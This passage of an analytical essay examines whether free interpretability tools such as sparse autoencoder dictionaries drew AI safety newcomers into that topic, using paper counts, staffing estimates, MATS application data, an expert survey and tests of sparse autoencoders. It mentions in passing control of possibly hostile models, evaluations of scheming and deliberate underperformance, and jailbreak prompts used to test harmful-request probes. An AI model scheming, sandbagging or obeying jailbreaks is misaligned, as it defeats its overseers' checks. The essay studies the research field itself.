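| New designs meant to be safe from the start | 13 | 2% |

The largest agenda within interpretability is sparse coding, with 44 entries. This is the review's name for splitting activations into features, mostly with SAEs. Reverse engineering, which works out the steps of a model's computation, has 33 entries. Steering has 15, and data attribution, which traces a model's behaviour to particular training examples, has 12. Model diffing, which compares a model before and after fine-tuning, has 9, and causal abstraction, which tests whether a network carries out a given algorithm, has 3.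 Sparse coding makes up 22% of interpretability and is about four times the size of the average agenda, but it is only 5.7% of the whole list.

The largest agenda, with 57 entries, is red-teaming, in which researchers attack models to make them misbehave. It relies very little on interpretability tools, but an attack on a chat model costs little and gives a result within minutes, so quick feedback may attract researchers here too. They may also consider finding failures urgent.

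Furman and Teodoridis's measure of spread, which is zero when all work is in one category, gives 0.85 for the whole list. It would be 0.88 if all 74 agendas with entries were the same size, so the work looks widely spread. But the result depends on how finely the compilers divided the work. If the seven areas in the table are the categories, the measure is 0.53, and the maximum is 0.62.

Some entries are duplicates. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* appears under three agendas, and the red-teaming list includes one auditing tool, Petri, twice. A commenter also found three invented titles on another agenda's list, probably written by a language model, which the compilers have since replaced. The count for sparse coding leaves out several papers that use SAEs or close relatives of them, because they are listed under steering or model diffing. The count is also a poor measure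 of enthusiasm for SAEs, since at least eight of the 44 entries, judging by their titles, test the method or argue against it.

The review's omissions create a more serious bias. It excludes policy, misuse and most security work, and it can't include work that companies keep private. Arb Research concedes that it mostly captures "legible work on legible problems", meaning work that people can already write papers about. A topic with cheap tools produces such papers quickly, so it will look larger on this list than a topic where the same number of people spend a year on one experiment.

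The review's staffing estimates are rough, but they are a reason not to infer crowding from papers alone. They put 50 to 100 full-time researchers on sparse coding and 100 to 200 on reverse engineering. That is 0.4 to 0.9 entries per person for sparse coding and 0.2 to 0.3 for reverse engineering, which has more people but fewer papers. Sparse coding has about 15 times as many entries as causal abstraction, but only about four times as many people (75 against 20, taking the middle of each range).

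### The 2024 and 2025 editions

If released dictionaries led researchers to work on SAEs, the topic's share should have grown after the first big release in mid-2024. *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2024* (2024) allows a rough comparison.

| Agenda | Entries in 2024 | Entries in 2025 | Researchers in 2024 | Researchers in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse coding | 17 | 44 | 10–50 | 50–100 |
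| Steering | 12 | 15 | 10 or more | 20–100 |
| Causal abstraction | 5 | 3 | 1–10 | 10–30 |
| Control (getting useful work from models that may be hostile) | 5 | 22 | 9 | 5–50 |
| Weak models supervising strong ones | 5 | 4 | 10–50 | 2–20 |
| Whole review | about 300 | about 800 | | |

The number of sparse coding entries grew by a factor of 2.6, but so did the review's whole list, so sparse coding's share stayed at about 6%. Most of this growth can't have come from new researchers, because Arb Research estimates that the field grows by about 20% a year, which would have taken the list from 300 entries to about 360. The rest must come mainly from a more thorough search or from people publishing more, so only the shares are worth comparing.

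Control's share rose from under 2% to almost 3%, although control had no equivalent of a released dictionary. Steering's share fell from 4% to 2%, although steering needs only a few dozen prompts. Part of that fall is probably due to relabelling, because the 2025 edition lists 11 entries under a separate agenda for monitoring concepts in activations.

Sparse coding's share stayed flat, which is weak evidence against a large effect of the dictionaries. A large effect is still possible, because the 2024 edition includes several months after the first big release, and disappointing test results in 2025 may have driven away as many people as the dictionaries attracted. The staffing estimates for sparse coding rose, but the earlier range ends at 50 and the later one starts there, so they are consistent with anything from almost no growth to a tenfold increase.

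### People by organisation

*AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (McAleese, 2025) counts people instead of papers. It lists 67 active organisations and estimates the number of full-time technical safety researchers at each from team pages, LinkedIn profiles and publications. The total is 604, roughly double McAleese's estimate of 300 for 2022. Organisations labelled as interpretability have 122 of these researchers (20%), those labelled as evaluations have 100, and those working on control have 11. The largest category, miscellaneous, has 190.

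Each organisation gets only one label, so all 40 people at Anthropic count as interpretability researchers, although the company has several other safety teams. All 30 at Google DeepMind count as miscellaneous, although its interpretability team made Gemma Scope. Interpretability's share of the total would be 14% if none of these 70 people worked on it and 25% if all of them did.

The total is probably too low. One commenter put Google DeepMind's safety team at more than 40. Another noticed that McAleese's figures for past years rise with each revision, and estimated that the current figure may miss a third to a half of the field. McAleese also reports growth of 21% a year, but calculates it by assuming that every organisation has had its present staff since it was founded.

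The founding dates themselves are more informative. Grouping McAleese's active organisations by the year in which they started gives the following picture.

| Founded | Researchers in 2025 | At interpretability organisations | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 or earlier | 244 | 40 | 16% |
| 2022 | 117 | 17 | 15% |
| 2023 | 136 | 8 | 6% |
| 2024 | 83 | 57 | 69% |
| 2025 | 24 | 0 | 0% |

The jump in 2024 coincides with the first big dictionaries, but it is weaker evidence for an effect of cheap tools than the timing suggests. Of the 57 people, 44 work at two organisations, Goodfire and Transluce, which had money to hire staff and build their own tools. A released dictionary is more useful to people without those resources. The year before, 100 of the 136 people were at three new evaluation organisations, half of them at the UK government's AI Security Institute. A topic can therefore dominate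 a year's new organisations because a government or an investor decides to fund it.

Arb Research's staffing ranges for the 14 interpretability agendas add up to between 384 and 934 people, at least three times McAleese's figure. Arb counts some people under several agendas and includes more academics than McAleese does. The number of interpretability researchers is therefore very uncertain, although the topic's share of the field is similar in both sources.

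### Newcomers are the hardest to count

The claim about cheap tools mainly concerns newcomers, whom these lists cover least well. Many people enter the field through training programmes such as MATS and the part-time SPAR, which pair them with experienced mentors. McAleese's table lists 20 people at MATS, all labelled miscellaneous, and omits SPAR.

Even a complete breakdown of such a programme's places by topic might not show what newcomers want to work on. Suppose that 60% of applicants want to work on interpretability, but the programme has only enough mentors to give the topic 30% of its places. The 30% then reflects the supply of mentors rather than the applicants' preferences. Asking applicants for their second choice as well would come closer to measuring diversion than any count of papers, because it would show which topic interpretability applicants would otherwise have taken up.

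Workshops attract many people whom the lists miss. Lee and Arcuschin Moreno report in *Workshop on Mechanistic Interpretability* that more than 600 people attended a workshop on mechanistic interpretability, the study of the mechanisms inside neural networks, at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS in 2025. That is about as many people as McAleese counted in the whole technical field. Most were presumably students, academics and curious visitors from other parts of machine learning. Any of them who go on to do safety research count as new entrants to the field rather than as researchers diverted from other safety topics.

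Submissions to such workshops are an unreliable measure of growth. The call for papers for the 2026 workshop, *Mech Interp Workshop @ ICML 2026*, invites unpublished work, papers under review at NeurIPS and papers already accepted by the main ICML conference, so the same paper can appear in several counts. Machine learning as a whole is also very large. ICML received 23,918 submissions in 2026, according to Heidelberg University's *ICML 2026* (2026). A rise in interpretability submissions would mean little unless it outpaced the growth of the conference.

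### Which models researchers study

Cheap tools could also concentrate research on a few models, even if the topics stay varied. In their survey of 184 papers, Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues found that most recent interpretability papers used weak models. For *MIB* (2025), a benchmark that compares interpretability methods, Mueller and colleagues chose four models, partly for their prominence in the field: GPT-2 Small (117 million parameters), Qwen-2.5 0.5B, Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B. The two largest have had public dictionaries, Gemma Scope and Llama Scope, since 2024.

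A benchmark like this can keep research concentrated on the same few models. Its public leaderboard starts with results for these four, which gives anyone with a new method a good reason to test it on them. Studying the same models is useful to a point, just as biologists learned a great deal from the same few strains of mice because each laboratory could build on the others' results. But a mechanism in GPT-2 Small may not exist in a modern model, and Mueller and colleagues caution that such a small model may work in qualitatively different ways from larger ones.

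Only one title on the 2025 sparse coding list names a model, so finding out how much dictionaries influence the choice of model would require reading the papers. The most useful comparison would be between SAE papers and papers that use only probes or steering vectors, because both need an open model but only SAE papers benefit from a released dictionary. If the same share of each group uses Gemma 2 2B, the model's convenient size is a better explanation for the choice than its dictionary.

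### Attention and expert ratings

A topic with a large share of papers is crowded only if its promise doesn't justify that share. Between December 2024 and March 2025, O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues asked researchers to rate 105 areas of technical safety and security research (*Expert Survey*, 2025). The survey was partly a response to the worry that newcomers and funders follow the most visible laboratories and crowd out more valuable work.

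Respondents rated their agreement with two statements about each area on a scale from 1 to 5. The importance statement was that solving the area's core problems would significantly reduce the risk of severe harm from AI, meaning more than 100 deaths or $10 billion in damage. The tractability statement was that an extra $10 million over two years would bring significant, measurable progress. An area's promise score is its average importance rating multiplied by its average tractability rating, so the maximum is 25.

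The table pairs some of these scores with the most similar agendas in Arb Research's 2025 review. The matches are approximate, and the ranges that combine several agendas count some people more than once.

| Area in the survey | Promise score | Most similar agendas | Entries | Researchers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluations for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks | 20.2 | Evaluations for weapons of mass destruction | 6 | 10–50 |
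| Evaluating deception, scheming, situational awareness and persuasion | 20.2 | Three evaluation agendas | 31 | 90–210 |
| Detecting hidden capabilities | 18.6 | Evaluations for deliberate underperformance | 9 | 10–50 |
| Measuring and evaluating groups of AIs | 18.4 | Tools for aligning multiple AIs | 12 | 10–15 |
| Validating and applying interpretability methods | 17.5 | All of interpretability | 202 | 384–934 |
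| Control of untrusted models | 17.0 | Control | 22 | 5–50 |
| Eliciting latent knowledge (what a model knows but doesn't say) | 13.8 | Extracting latent knowledge | 9 | 20–40 |

Experts and authors agree about evaluations, which dominate the top of the survey and make up almost a quarter of the review. They differ most clearly on research into groups of interacting AIs. Respondents rated three areas of this research slightly above interpretability, but the agenda for tools in this area has only 10 to 15 researchers. The low count for weapons evaluations is weaker evidence of a difference, since the review excludes misuse and much of this work happens in private.

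Interpretability rates well in the survey. Validating and applying its methods came 13th, just behind understanding how language models reason, which has the same score. (Understanding reasoning scored 3.5 for tractability, so it shouldn't be on the top list under the survey's rule, which requires at least 4 on both scales.) The ratings favour checking and applying interpretability methods over inventing more of them, but they don't support the view that interpretability as a whole is a poor use of researchers. They also predate most of the 2025 tests of SAEs.

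The ranking is fragile, however. Only 53 of the 515 people invited took part, and many areas had three or four ratings. Four people rated the tractability of understanding how models reason. If one of them had scored it two points higher, the area's promise score would have risen from 17.5 to 20.0, moving it from 12th place to 4th. Respondents also rated only areas they knew well, so largely different people scored interpretability and groups of AIs, and they may have a stake in the fields they rated.

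The survey's promise score also doesn't measure the promise of adding one more researcher, because neither statement covers how many people already work on an area. If a researcher costs $250,000 a year, $10 million pays for 20 people for two years. That would more than double the number of people building tools for groups of AIs but add only 20% to 40% to the number working on sparse coding. If returns diminish as a field grows, the same score should count for more in the smaller field. This strengthens the case for sending the next newcomer to research on groups of AIs, if there are mentors to take them.

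### Why counts cannot show the cause

None of these figures can show that open tools caused the concentration, since SAEs were popular before the big releases. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of mechanistic interpretability, notes that researchers were extracting features from models with billions of parameters by mid-2024. At least nine of the 17 sparse coding entries in the 2024 review appeared before Gemma Scope, which is itself one of the 17.

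A topic's popularity also leads people to build tools for it. Google DeepMind's team made Gemma Scope because it was already working on SAEs, and Lin rebuilt Neuronpedia around SAEs when an SAE researcher suggested it. The numbers of tools and papers would then rise together even if no newcomer had chosen a topic because of its tools.

Interpretability also had surges before any of these tools existed. Barez and colleagues describe a surge of work on probes between 2016 and 2019, when researchers used them to look for information such as a sentence's length or grammar. This could mean interpretability attracts people even without special software. But probes were easy to use from the start, so it could equally mean researchers have always preferred convenient methods.

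### A test that could show it

A better test would use the design of the mouse study by Murray and colleagues. Researchers would count the interpretability papers on a model before and after someone released a dictionary for it, then compare the change with that for similar models without a dictionary.

Gemma 2 2B is a poor choice of model because Google released it on the same day as Gemma Scope, so it was never available without a dictionary. Llama 3.1 8B had only about three months without one. Gemma 3 had nine months, since it came out in March 2025 and its dictionaries in December. Because those dictionaries cover every size of Gemma 3, the comparison models would have to come from other developers and be similar in size and ability. Coding agents improved a great deal over this period, but they made work on all of these models easier, so they should not bias the comparison much.

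Laboratories probably make dictionaries for models they expect to be popular. To allow for this, the researchers should check that the number of papers on both groups of models was growing at the same rate before the dictionaries were released. They should also count papers that use the models for something other than interpretability. If the number of those papers rises as fast as the number of interpretability papers after the release, the model has simply become more popular.

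Switching between models is harder to deal with. Suppose that model X gets a dictionary and model Y does not, and that each had 20 interpretability papers in the year before. Without the dictionary, both would have had 40 in the following year. The dictionary brings five papers from newcomers to X and persuades the authors of five others to use X instead of Y. X then has 50 papers and Y has 35. The comparison gives an effect of

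(50 − 20) − (35 − 20) = 15,

but interpretability has gained only five papers. A large result could therefore mean only that researchers prefer models with dictionaries.

To find out whether dictionaries draw people to the topic, the researchers would also have to check each author's earlier publications. Authors with no earlier safety papers would be possible entrants, and those who had worked on other safety topics would be possible cases of diversion. The researchers would need to survey newcomers too, because students who would otherwise have chosen another safety topic for their first paper would still look like entrants.

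Much of the material is already public. Arb Research has released its code and about 3,300 candidate links. Someone could add which model each paper used, whether the paper used a released dictionary, and what its authors had worked on before.

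## What researchers say draws newcomers

In a guide for aspiring interpretability researchers, last updated in September 2025, Neel Nanda recommends the work partly because he considers it "an unusually easy field to learn about on your own", with plenty of teaching material, modest computing needs and short feedback loops.

His plan for beginners depends on that convenience, because its pace would be impossible if each experiment meant training a large model for a week. They spend at most a month on the basics, then two to four weeks on throwaway projects of one to five days each. During these projects they should aim for a new plot every few minutes and change approach if they have learned nothing in two hours. After that they work in sprints of one or two weeks and drop each project unless it is going very well.

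The released tools also affect what beginners learn. Nanda counts SAEs among the essential techniques, but says beginners only need to be able to write code that uses one, not train one. One of his suggested first projects is to form a hypothesis about a small Gemma model from the graphs on Neuronpedia and then test it by other means. He advises against first projects that need a lot of computing power.

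Nanda has other reasons besides convenience. He wants to make highly capable AI safer, thinks that 99% of machine-learning researchers neglect what happens inside models, and enjoys the work. He tells beginners to treat their first projects as practice, without worrying about their importance, and to choose later ones more carefully. He also warns that newcomers often take up outdated ideas, and he describes small refinements and simple uses of SAEs as a fad that is nearly over. He writes that people motivated by safety should look at other topics too, because control and scalable oversight (ways of supervising AI on tasks that people can't easily check) seem neglected by comparison.

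Nanda admits to being "incredibly biased", and he uses the guide to advertise places to work with him at MATS, the mentoring programme. His remark that other topics are more neglected could put off applicants, so it deserves more weight than his praise of the field, though neither shows why other people joined.

### What newcomers chose

Nobody seems to have surveyed newcomers about why they picked their topic. Charbel-Raphaël Segerie, who taught classes on AI safety, gives one of the few frank accounts in *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability* (2023). Segerie recalls wanting to reuse a background in mathematics and machine learning, and going into interpretability "without asking too many questions".

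Other newcomers also seemed drawn to interpretability. In June 2023, 14 of the 16 final projects at ARENA, a training course in AI safety, were on interpretability. Hackathons on interpretability run by the organisation Apart Research drew 3.12 times as many participants as its other hackathons. All this happened before anyone had released a large dictionary, so dictionaries can't explain the interest, but it may have come from TransformerLens and its tutorials, which were already available.

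An organiser of that ARENA round gave a different explanation in the replies to Segerie's post. The organiser said that participants had spent a lot of time around people doing interesting interpretability work, and that the topic seemed a good way to try out research and improve their engineering. The projects were meant as practice and did not have to concern safety. When the course asked participants how their views had changed, some had a higher opinion of interpretability and some a lower one, but opinions of technical safety research as a whole improved more consistently. The organiser knew the participants and so was well placed to explain their choices, but later joined Nanda's group at MATS and so has a stake in the topic. The two explanations overlap, because quick experiments are part of what makes a topic good practice.

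Application data from MATS cover more people but don't include the reasons for their choices. The programme received 2,203 applications for its summer 2026 round, and 804 applicants reached the stage of choosing research streams, each with its own mentors (MATS, *B1 — How many applicants made it to each stage?*, 2026). A companion analysis, *A6 — Per-stream-cluster attribute profiles* (2026), groups the streams by topic. Mentors ranked the applicants they might accept.

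| Topic | Streams | People who applied to at least one | Share of them ranked by at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | 8 | 604 | 6.8% |
| Evaluations of dangerous capabilities | 11 | 699 | 8.6% |
| Control and oversight | 13 | 627 | 9.4% |
| Security | 2 | 142 | 2.8% |

Most applicants were not committed to one topic. Of the 804 people who could choose streams, 604 applied to interpretability and 699 to evaluations, so at least 499 people, or about 83% of the interpretability applicants, applied to both. If interpretability had been less attractive, most of its applicants would probably have tried for another safety topic, so at this stage it mostly draws people away from other safety topics. Some may have first become interested in safety because of interpretability, but these figures don't show which ones.

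Interpretability's total is the lowest of the three large topics, but it also had the fewest streams. If each applicant decided on each stream independently, these totals would imply that the chance of applying to any one stream was about 16% for interpretability, 17% for evaluations, and 11% for control and oversight. Real choices aren't independent, so this is only a rough correction. The figures also leave out Nanda's stream, which selects people separately (MATS, 2026). With it, interpretability might well have come first. These people applied after coding agents had made most topics easier, so their choices can't show what attracted people in 2023.

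The same analysis offers some support for Segerie's account of reusing a mathematical background. With other scores equal, an applicant whose mathematics score was one standard deviation higher had about three times the odds of being ranked by an interpretability stream. The score made little difference for the other two large topics. The estimate is uncertain because only 41 people were ranked for interpretability. If it is right, people with mathematical training may choose interpretability for the good reason that they are more useful there.

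### The case that researchers follow easy results

In *The Field of AI Alignment* (2024), alignment researcher John Wentworth argues that most people in the field work on easy problems instead of the ones likely to determine whether humanity survives.

Wentworth illustrates this with two invented graduates. Alice spends a few months on ways to elicit what a model knows but doesn't say. She learns why it is hard, realises she is getting nowhere and moves to AI governance. Bob spends the same months on debate, in which AI systems argue opposing sides in front of a human judge. He gets small but visible results, so he carries on and funders keep paying him. The field fills up with people like Bob even if nobody set out to find an easy problem. Wentworth concedes that, on this account, the easy problems could still be the right ones.

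He also thinks that people avoid hard problems without noticing. A third newcomer, Carol, sees that an AI could tamper with the sensors people use to check on it, in which case no measurement would reveal the failure. She wonders whether a solution could do without reliable sensors, can't see where to start, and within seconds goes back to something easier. Later she justifies the switch, for example by reasoning that the easier work will make some useful progress.

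Wentworth assumes that most researchers behave like this and refers readers elsewhere for the arguments. His story about Carol is also nearly impossible to test, because he would count any reason she gave as a rationalisation. One could more easily test his story about Alice and Bob, by checking whether people who start on hard problems leave sooner.

If Wentworth is right, open tools may matter less than they seem to. He mainly blames recruitment through university clubs for effective altruism, a movement that tries to do good as efficiently as possible. He argues that typical members lack the technical background to make progress on the hard problems, and he recommends people with roughly the skills of a postdoctoral physicist for that work. Without TransformerLens, such recruits would presumably have found some other easy topic. Interpretability is also not his main target. In later discussion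 he agreed that 90% of it is bad, but he thought the field might plausibly solve the core problems if it had about ten times as long.

Stephen Casper's criticism is narrower and easier to check. On 5 May 2024, Casper published ten predictions about Anthropic's next paper on SAEs. When the paper came out later that month, Casper judged that it had achieved three of the ten. For instance, the paper identified features relevant to safety but did not match other methods at finding and removing a harmful behaviour.

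In *EIS XIII* (2024), Casper calls such results "streetlight demos". The researchers trained an SAE, looked at what it had found, and showed what they could do with those features. Casper would rather they had first decided which changes to make to the model, then tried to make them with the SAE and compared the results with fine-tuning and other existing methods.

Casper thinks SAE research is worth doing but objects to the publicity. Anthropic's staff promoted the paper heavily, and Casper suspects the company arranged a *New York Times* article that appeared at the same time. If the publicity led newcomers to overestimate what SAEs could do, they chose the topic for its apparent promise rather than its convenience. The remedy for crowding would then be more careful claims and better tests, and making other topics more convenient would do little.

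Some readers defended the paper. One pointed out that Anthropic had been open about how much remained to be done. Another argued that it mattered whether the technique worked on a large model, which independent researchers could not test. This reader also said that eye-catching results help build excitement about the field, which implies that such demonstrations attract people.

### Replies to the critics, and how to test them

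A later reviewer of Wentworth's post objected that much of what he calls streetlighting is "correct prioritization by tractability". A newcomer might have a 1 in 1,000 chance of solving a problem worth 1,000 and a 1 in 5 chance of solving one worth 10. Trying the harder problem is then worth 1 on average and trying the easier one is worth 2, so the newcomer should choose the easier one. But if solving the easier problem is worth only 1, as Wentworth would probably say, its average drops to 0.2 and the harder problem is the better choice.

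The reply works only if "tractable" means that progress towards safety is likely. A topic on which beginners can quickly produce a plot is convenient, but not necessarily tractable. To separate the two, someone could ask newcomers, before they choose a topic, to rate several for importance, chance of useful progress and expected time to a first result. Newcomers who consistently choose the quickest of the topics they rate equally important and equally tractable are choosing by convenience. O'Brien and colleagues have already asked experts for the first two ratings, so only the third would be new.

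Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, defended fast feedback in the discussion of Segerie's post. He argued that safety researchers spend too much effort reasoning backwards from the result they want and too little looking for lines of research that give useful feedback. He gave the example of people who studied electricity before anyone understood it, who could not have listed its applications. But he accepted that, judging by Segerie's figures, junior researchers were probably giving interpretability too much weight.

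Nanda's guide sorts research skills by how quickly a person finds out whether they did well. Feedback comes within minutes or hours for debugging an experiment, weeks for deciding which experiment to do next, and months for having good ideas. Cheap tools shorten the first wait much more than the last. Bob also gets quick feedback, which keeps him where he is.

If fast feedback corrects mistakes about which direction to pursue, researchers should abandon a failing method sooner on topics where experiments are quick. To check this, one could pick methods that did badly in a well-known test and count how many new projects used them in each of the following months. The count should exclude projects already under way, since people often finish those regardless.

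The remaining defence is that beginners learn skills in interpretability and then take them to other topics. Segerie partly agrees, calling interpretability a "honeypot" that attracts technical people very well, most of whom should then work on something else. If they do move on, early crowding does little harm, and cheap tools are a good way to recruit. Most of the fast skills on Nanda's list, such as planning, running and debugging experiments, would be useful on any topic that involves code.

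It isn't known whether people do move on to other topics. In 2024 MATS surveyed former participants in its first four programmes. Of the 72 who replied, 78% were doing alignment research and only one was working on making AI more capable, but the survey summary doesn't show how many had changed topic within safety. Only 46% of those eligible replied, and people who had left the field may have been less likely to answer. A better check would use publications to compare each person's first topic with their topic three years later, both for people who began on interpretability and for those who began on other topics.

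### Mentors, publicity and curiosity

Interpretability researcher Adrià Garriga-Alonso gives an explanation of the SAE surge that has little to do with tools. *The Sparse Autoencoders bubble has popped, but they are still promising* attributes much of the excitement of 2023 and 2024 to Nanda's "charisma" and to the number of enthusiastic young people he was mentoring.

This is plausible because Nanda has worked with about 60 participants at MATS alone, while Arb Research put the whole field of sparse coding at 50 to 100 full-time researchers in 2025. Many of the 60 must have worked on other things, but even a third of them would be a noticeable share of the field. Still, this is the impression of one colleague, Garriga-Alonso, who did not follow the excitement at its peak and worked on small networks for which SAEs were no help. That position gives some distance from the fashion but also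 less direct knowledge of why people joined.

Garriga-Alonso also mentions Golden Gate Claude. In May 2024 Anthropic took an SAE feature for the Golden Gate Bridge, turned it up inside its model Claude, and briefly let the public talk to the result. The model brought up the bridge constantly, so anyone could see what a feature was without software or training.

The demonstration came only about two months before Gemma Scope, so either could have caused a rise in SAE work in late 2024. Comparing models with and without dictionaries would partly separate the two effects, because the publicity should raise interest in both kinds of model. But a student drawn to SAE work by the demonstration might then choose Gemma 2 because its dictionary was free. In the comparison, that student would look like someone the dictionary had attracted.

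Some people may find the work absorbing. In a talk, *Mechanistic Interpretability*, Nanda called the field "a really fun nerd snipe", meaning a puzzle that curious people can't resist. Others believe in the work. One participant in the discussion of Segerie's post thought so many people worked on interpretability mainly because they saw no promising alternative, and that critics would do best to make a solid case for the alternatives. Segerie later became more hopeful about interpretability, mainly because of SAEs and steering-like methods, but still stood by the advice on priorities.

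### Telling tools from mentors

The people who made the tools often also taught newcomers. Nanda, for example, made TransformerLens, and his team made Gemma Scope. According to MATS's *Advance your career in AI alignment & security*, Joseph Bloom, who advised Lin on Neuronpedia, had Nanda as a mentor at MATS, maintained TransformerLens and wrote SAELens.

Tools that make experiments quick also make mentoring easier. In *Neel Nanda MATS Applications Open*, Nanda asks applicants to spend about 12 hours on an interpretability problem they choose and send in what they find. Because a small experiment fits into that time, he can select people on the research they submit. A mentor whose experiments take a month would have to rely on CVs and interviews.

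When two causes strengthen each other like this, it may be impossible to say how much each contributed. Suppose that a topic would attract 2 newcomers a year with neither tools nor mentors, 5 with tools alone, 6 with mentors alone and 20 with both. Removing the tools would mean 14 fewer newcomers and removing the mentors 15 fewer, which adds up to 29, although tools and mentors together brought in only 18. One person could therefore truthfully credit the surge mostly to Nanda and another mostly to free software.

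A change in mentoring at MATS in 2024 could help separate the influence of mentoring from that of tools, which kept improving. After its winter programme, MATS decided to shift away from "such a large interpretability dominance", and it planned to reduce interpretability from 44% of participants' research to 35% for the summer. Interpretability was still the most popular topic among applicants that year, but they had little time to react. Applicants' preferences over the next two years would be more informative.

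Tools have also appeared without much mentoring. Alibaba released its Qwen-Scope dictionaries with no obvious equivalent of Nanda's training of newcomers. If SAE work on Qwen models by people outside mentoring programmes increases as much as similar work on Gemma 2 did after Gemma Scope was released, the dictionaries themselves are probably attracting users. But SAEs were less fashionable by 2026, so a smaller increase would be hard to interpret.

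Late 2025 may offer the clearest test of whether newcomers follow mentors or convenience. In September Nanda was telling newcomers to avoid routine SAE projects, but in December his own team released Gemma Scope 2, which made those projects easier. Newcomers who follow mentors should have started fewer of them in 2026, with the sharpest drop among people close to Nanda, while those who follow convenience should have started more, especially on Gemma 3. Counting the projects would require separating routine uses of SAEs from those Nanda still encouraged, such as exploring a behaviour that nobody yet understands.

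## Tests of the popular methods, and where researchers went next

By September 2025, when Nanda was advising newcomers against routine projects on sparse autoencoders (SAEs), several groups, including his own team, had compared SAEs with simpler methods, and the simpler methods had usually performed better. These comparisons test whether interpretability's most popular method was worth the effort, but they can't show how many people should work in the field.

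### Recognising harmful requests

Nobody has a list of the true concepts inside a language model, so researchers can't check a dictionary directly. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2025) tried an indirect check in a March research update from Google DeepMind. They reasoned that if SAEs will one day help with something as hard as exposing a deceptive model, they should already help with some ordinary task. They chose the task of recognising harmful user requests to a chat model.

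The training set had 4,046 prompts. Some of the harmful ones included a *jailbreak*, wording meant to trick a model into complying. Some of the harmless ones quoted a harmful request but asked only for something innocent, such as the number of words in it. Another 3,850 prompts came from different sources and used jailbreaks and innocent instructions absent from the training set.

A linear probe on Gemma 2 9B weighs thousands of numbers, so it can learn patterns that hold only in the training data. The team expected that a probe limited to a few SAE features would avoid this and do better on the unfamiliar prompts, as long as the features matched real concepts.

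On unfamiliar prompts, the linear probe scored 0.999, meaning it ranked a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one 99.9% of the time. Probes that used a single SAE feature scored lower, although the best came close in some cases. Using five or more features mostly closed the gap, but SAE probes that were nearly perfect on familiar prompts still lost more accuracy on unfamiliar ones than the linear probe did.

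Gemma Scope's SAEs for the chat model were not ideal for the task because Google DeepMind had trained them on ordinary text formatted as user prompts, without any of the model's replies. The team fine-tuned them on conversations, which helped, but not enough. Some of the shortfall comes from information that SAEs lose when they reconstruct activations. When the team trained a probe on the reconstructions instead of the model's original activations, its performance on unfamiliar prompts fell by 0.048 with the released SAEs and by 0.039 with the fine-tuned ones.

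SAEs did help with preparing the data. One of the features that best separated harmful from harmless prompts responded to question marks. Only the harmless set contained questions, so a probe could have scored well by detecting punctuation. The team removed this and similar differences before the final comparison, which presumably improved the linear probes too, so the comparison somewhat understates what SAEs contributed.

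The test, together with other groups' results, led the team to make SAE research a lower priority. The team also speculated that interpretability researchers were "somewhat over invested in SAEs", because that much investment had made most sense when SAEs might still transform the rest of the field. This is the most direct judgement of crowding from people who know the method well, but it is a guess about SAEs, not about interpretability as a whole. The test also made the team more optimistic about linear probes, which it thought developers could already use for cheap monitoring.

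### What the loss counts against

In the discussion of the update, the interpretability researcher Sam Marks argued that the test provided little evidence about SAEs. He said that even a perfect dictionary might not have produced a better probe, because the experiment tested whether classifiers generalise better when they depend on only a few human concepts. He had never seen a strong reason to expect that they would.

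Marks preferred tests in which a person reads the features and discards the ones that should not matter. In earlier work, Marks and colleagues studied a classifier that guessed people's professions from their biographies, partly by relying on gender. They removed the features related to gender without using any examples labelled by gender, which few other methods can do. Someone later found that deleting gendered words from the text also worked well. Marks accepted that the task was easier than it had seemed, and became less confident that the method would work on harder ones.

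Marks also thought that many of these defeats should lower people's opinion of interpretability in general. Marks counts a linear probe used only as a classifier as an ordinary machine-learning method, because it explains nothing about the model. If such a probe is enough for a task, the task didn't need interpretability. But the distinction matters less for deciding what newcomers should learn, since someone who can load an open model and read its activations can train a probe the same afternoon.

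A member of the team replied that this experiment was only one reason for the change of priorities. Other attempted uses had also failed, researchers kept finding flaws in the features, and the few successes seemed contrived. The team member added that if SAEs were as good as people hoped, "it really should not be this hard to find good use cases".

### Probing, steering and dictionaries of random directions

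Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, tested probes under four difficult conditions: few examples, very unequal classes, wrong labels and data that differed from the training set. SAE probes sometimes won on individual datasets, but someone with a new dataset doesn't know in advance whether it will be one of those. The researchers therefore also built methods that could draw on both SAE probes and baselines, and these did not consistently beat combinations of baselines alone. Simple methods could also detect misleading patterns in datasets, so the question-mark discovery may not have needed an SAE.

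AxBench, a benchmark that Wu and colleagues published in January 2025, compared methods for steering models. The simplest approach, asking for the concept in the prompt, worked best, followed by fine-tuning. SAEs were not competitive at steering or at detecting concepts.

Later that year Arad, Mueller and Belinkov replied that SAEs steer much better if the experimenter chooses the right features. A feature that is active on texts about a concept does not necessarily make the model write about that concept. When they chose features by their effect on the model's output, steering improved two- to threefold and came close to methods that use labelled examples. In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* for May 2026, Goel, Kauvar and Turner report that a feature's connections to later parts of the model predict whether it will steer. Feature browsers mostly label features by the texts that activate them,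 so a newcomer who picks a feature by its label may be repeating the choice that made SAEs look bad in AxBench.

Two further studies questioned the scores that researchers use to judge dictionaries. In one, Heap and colleagues trained SAEs on language models with random weights, which had learned nothing. The resulting features received about the same automated interpretability scores as features from trained models. A good score can therefore reflect patterns in the text instead of anything the model has learned.

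In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) made artificial activations from 3,200 known features, with about 20 active at a time, and trained four kinds of SAE on them. In the more realistic version, where some features were far more common than others, all four kinds reconstructed the activations fairly well, explaining 71% of their variation. But three recovered only 7% to 9% of the features, and the fourth, TopK, recovered 43%.

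An SAE can miss most of the features and still score well, because common features dominate the reconstruction. With the frequencies that Korznikov and colleagues used, the most common 9% of features account for about 59% of all appearances, and the most common 43% for almost 99%. That would be a serious weakness for safety work if, as seems likely, a model rarely plans to deceive its users.

TopK also recovered 99.9% of the features when all of them were equally common, while the other kinds recovered almost none. The result therefore depends partly on the design, and a better design might fix some of the problem. Unlike the artificial activations, real ones may not be sums of separate features.

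Korznikov and colleagues then trained SAEs on Gemma 2 2B and compared them with versions in which part of the SAE stayed at or near its random starting values.

| Measure | Fully trained SAEs | Partly random baselines |
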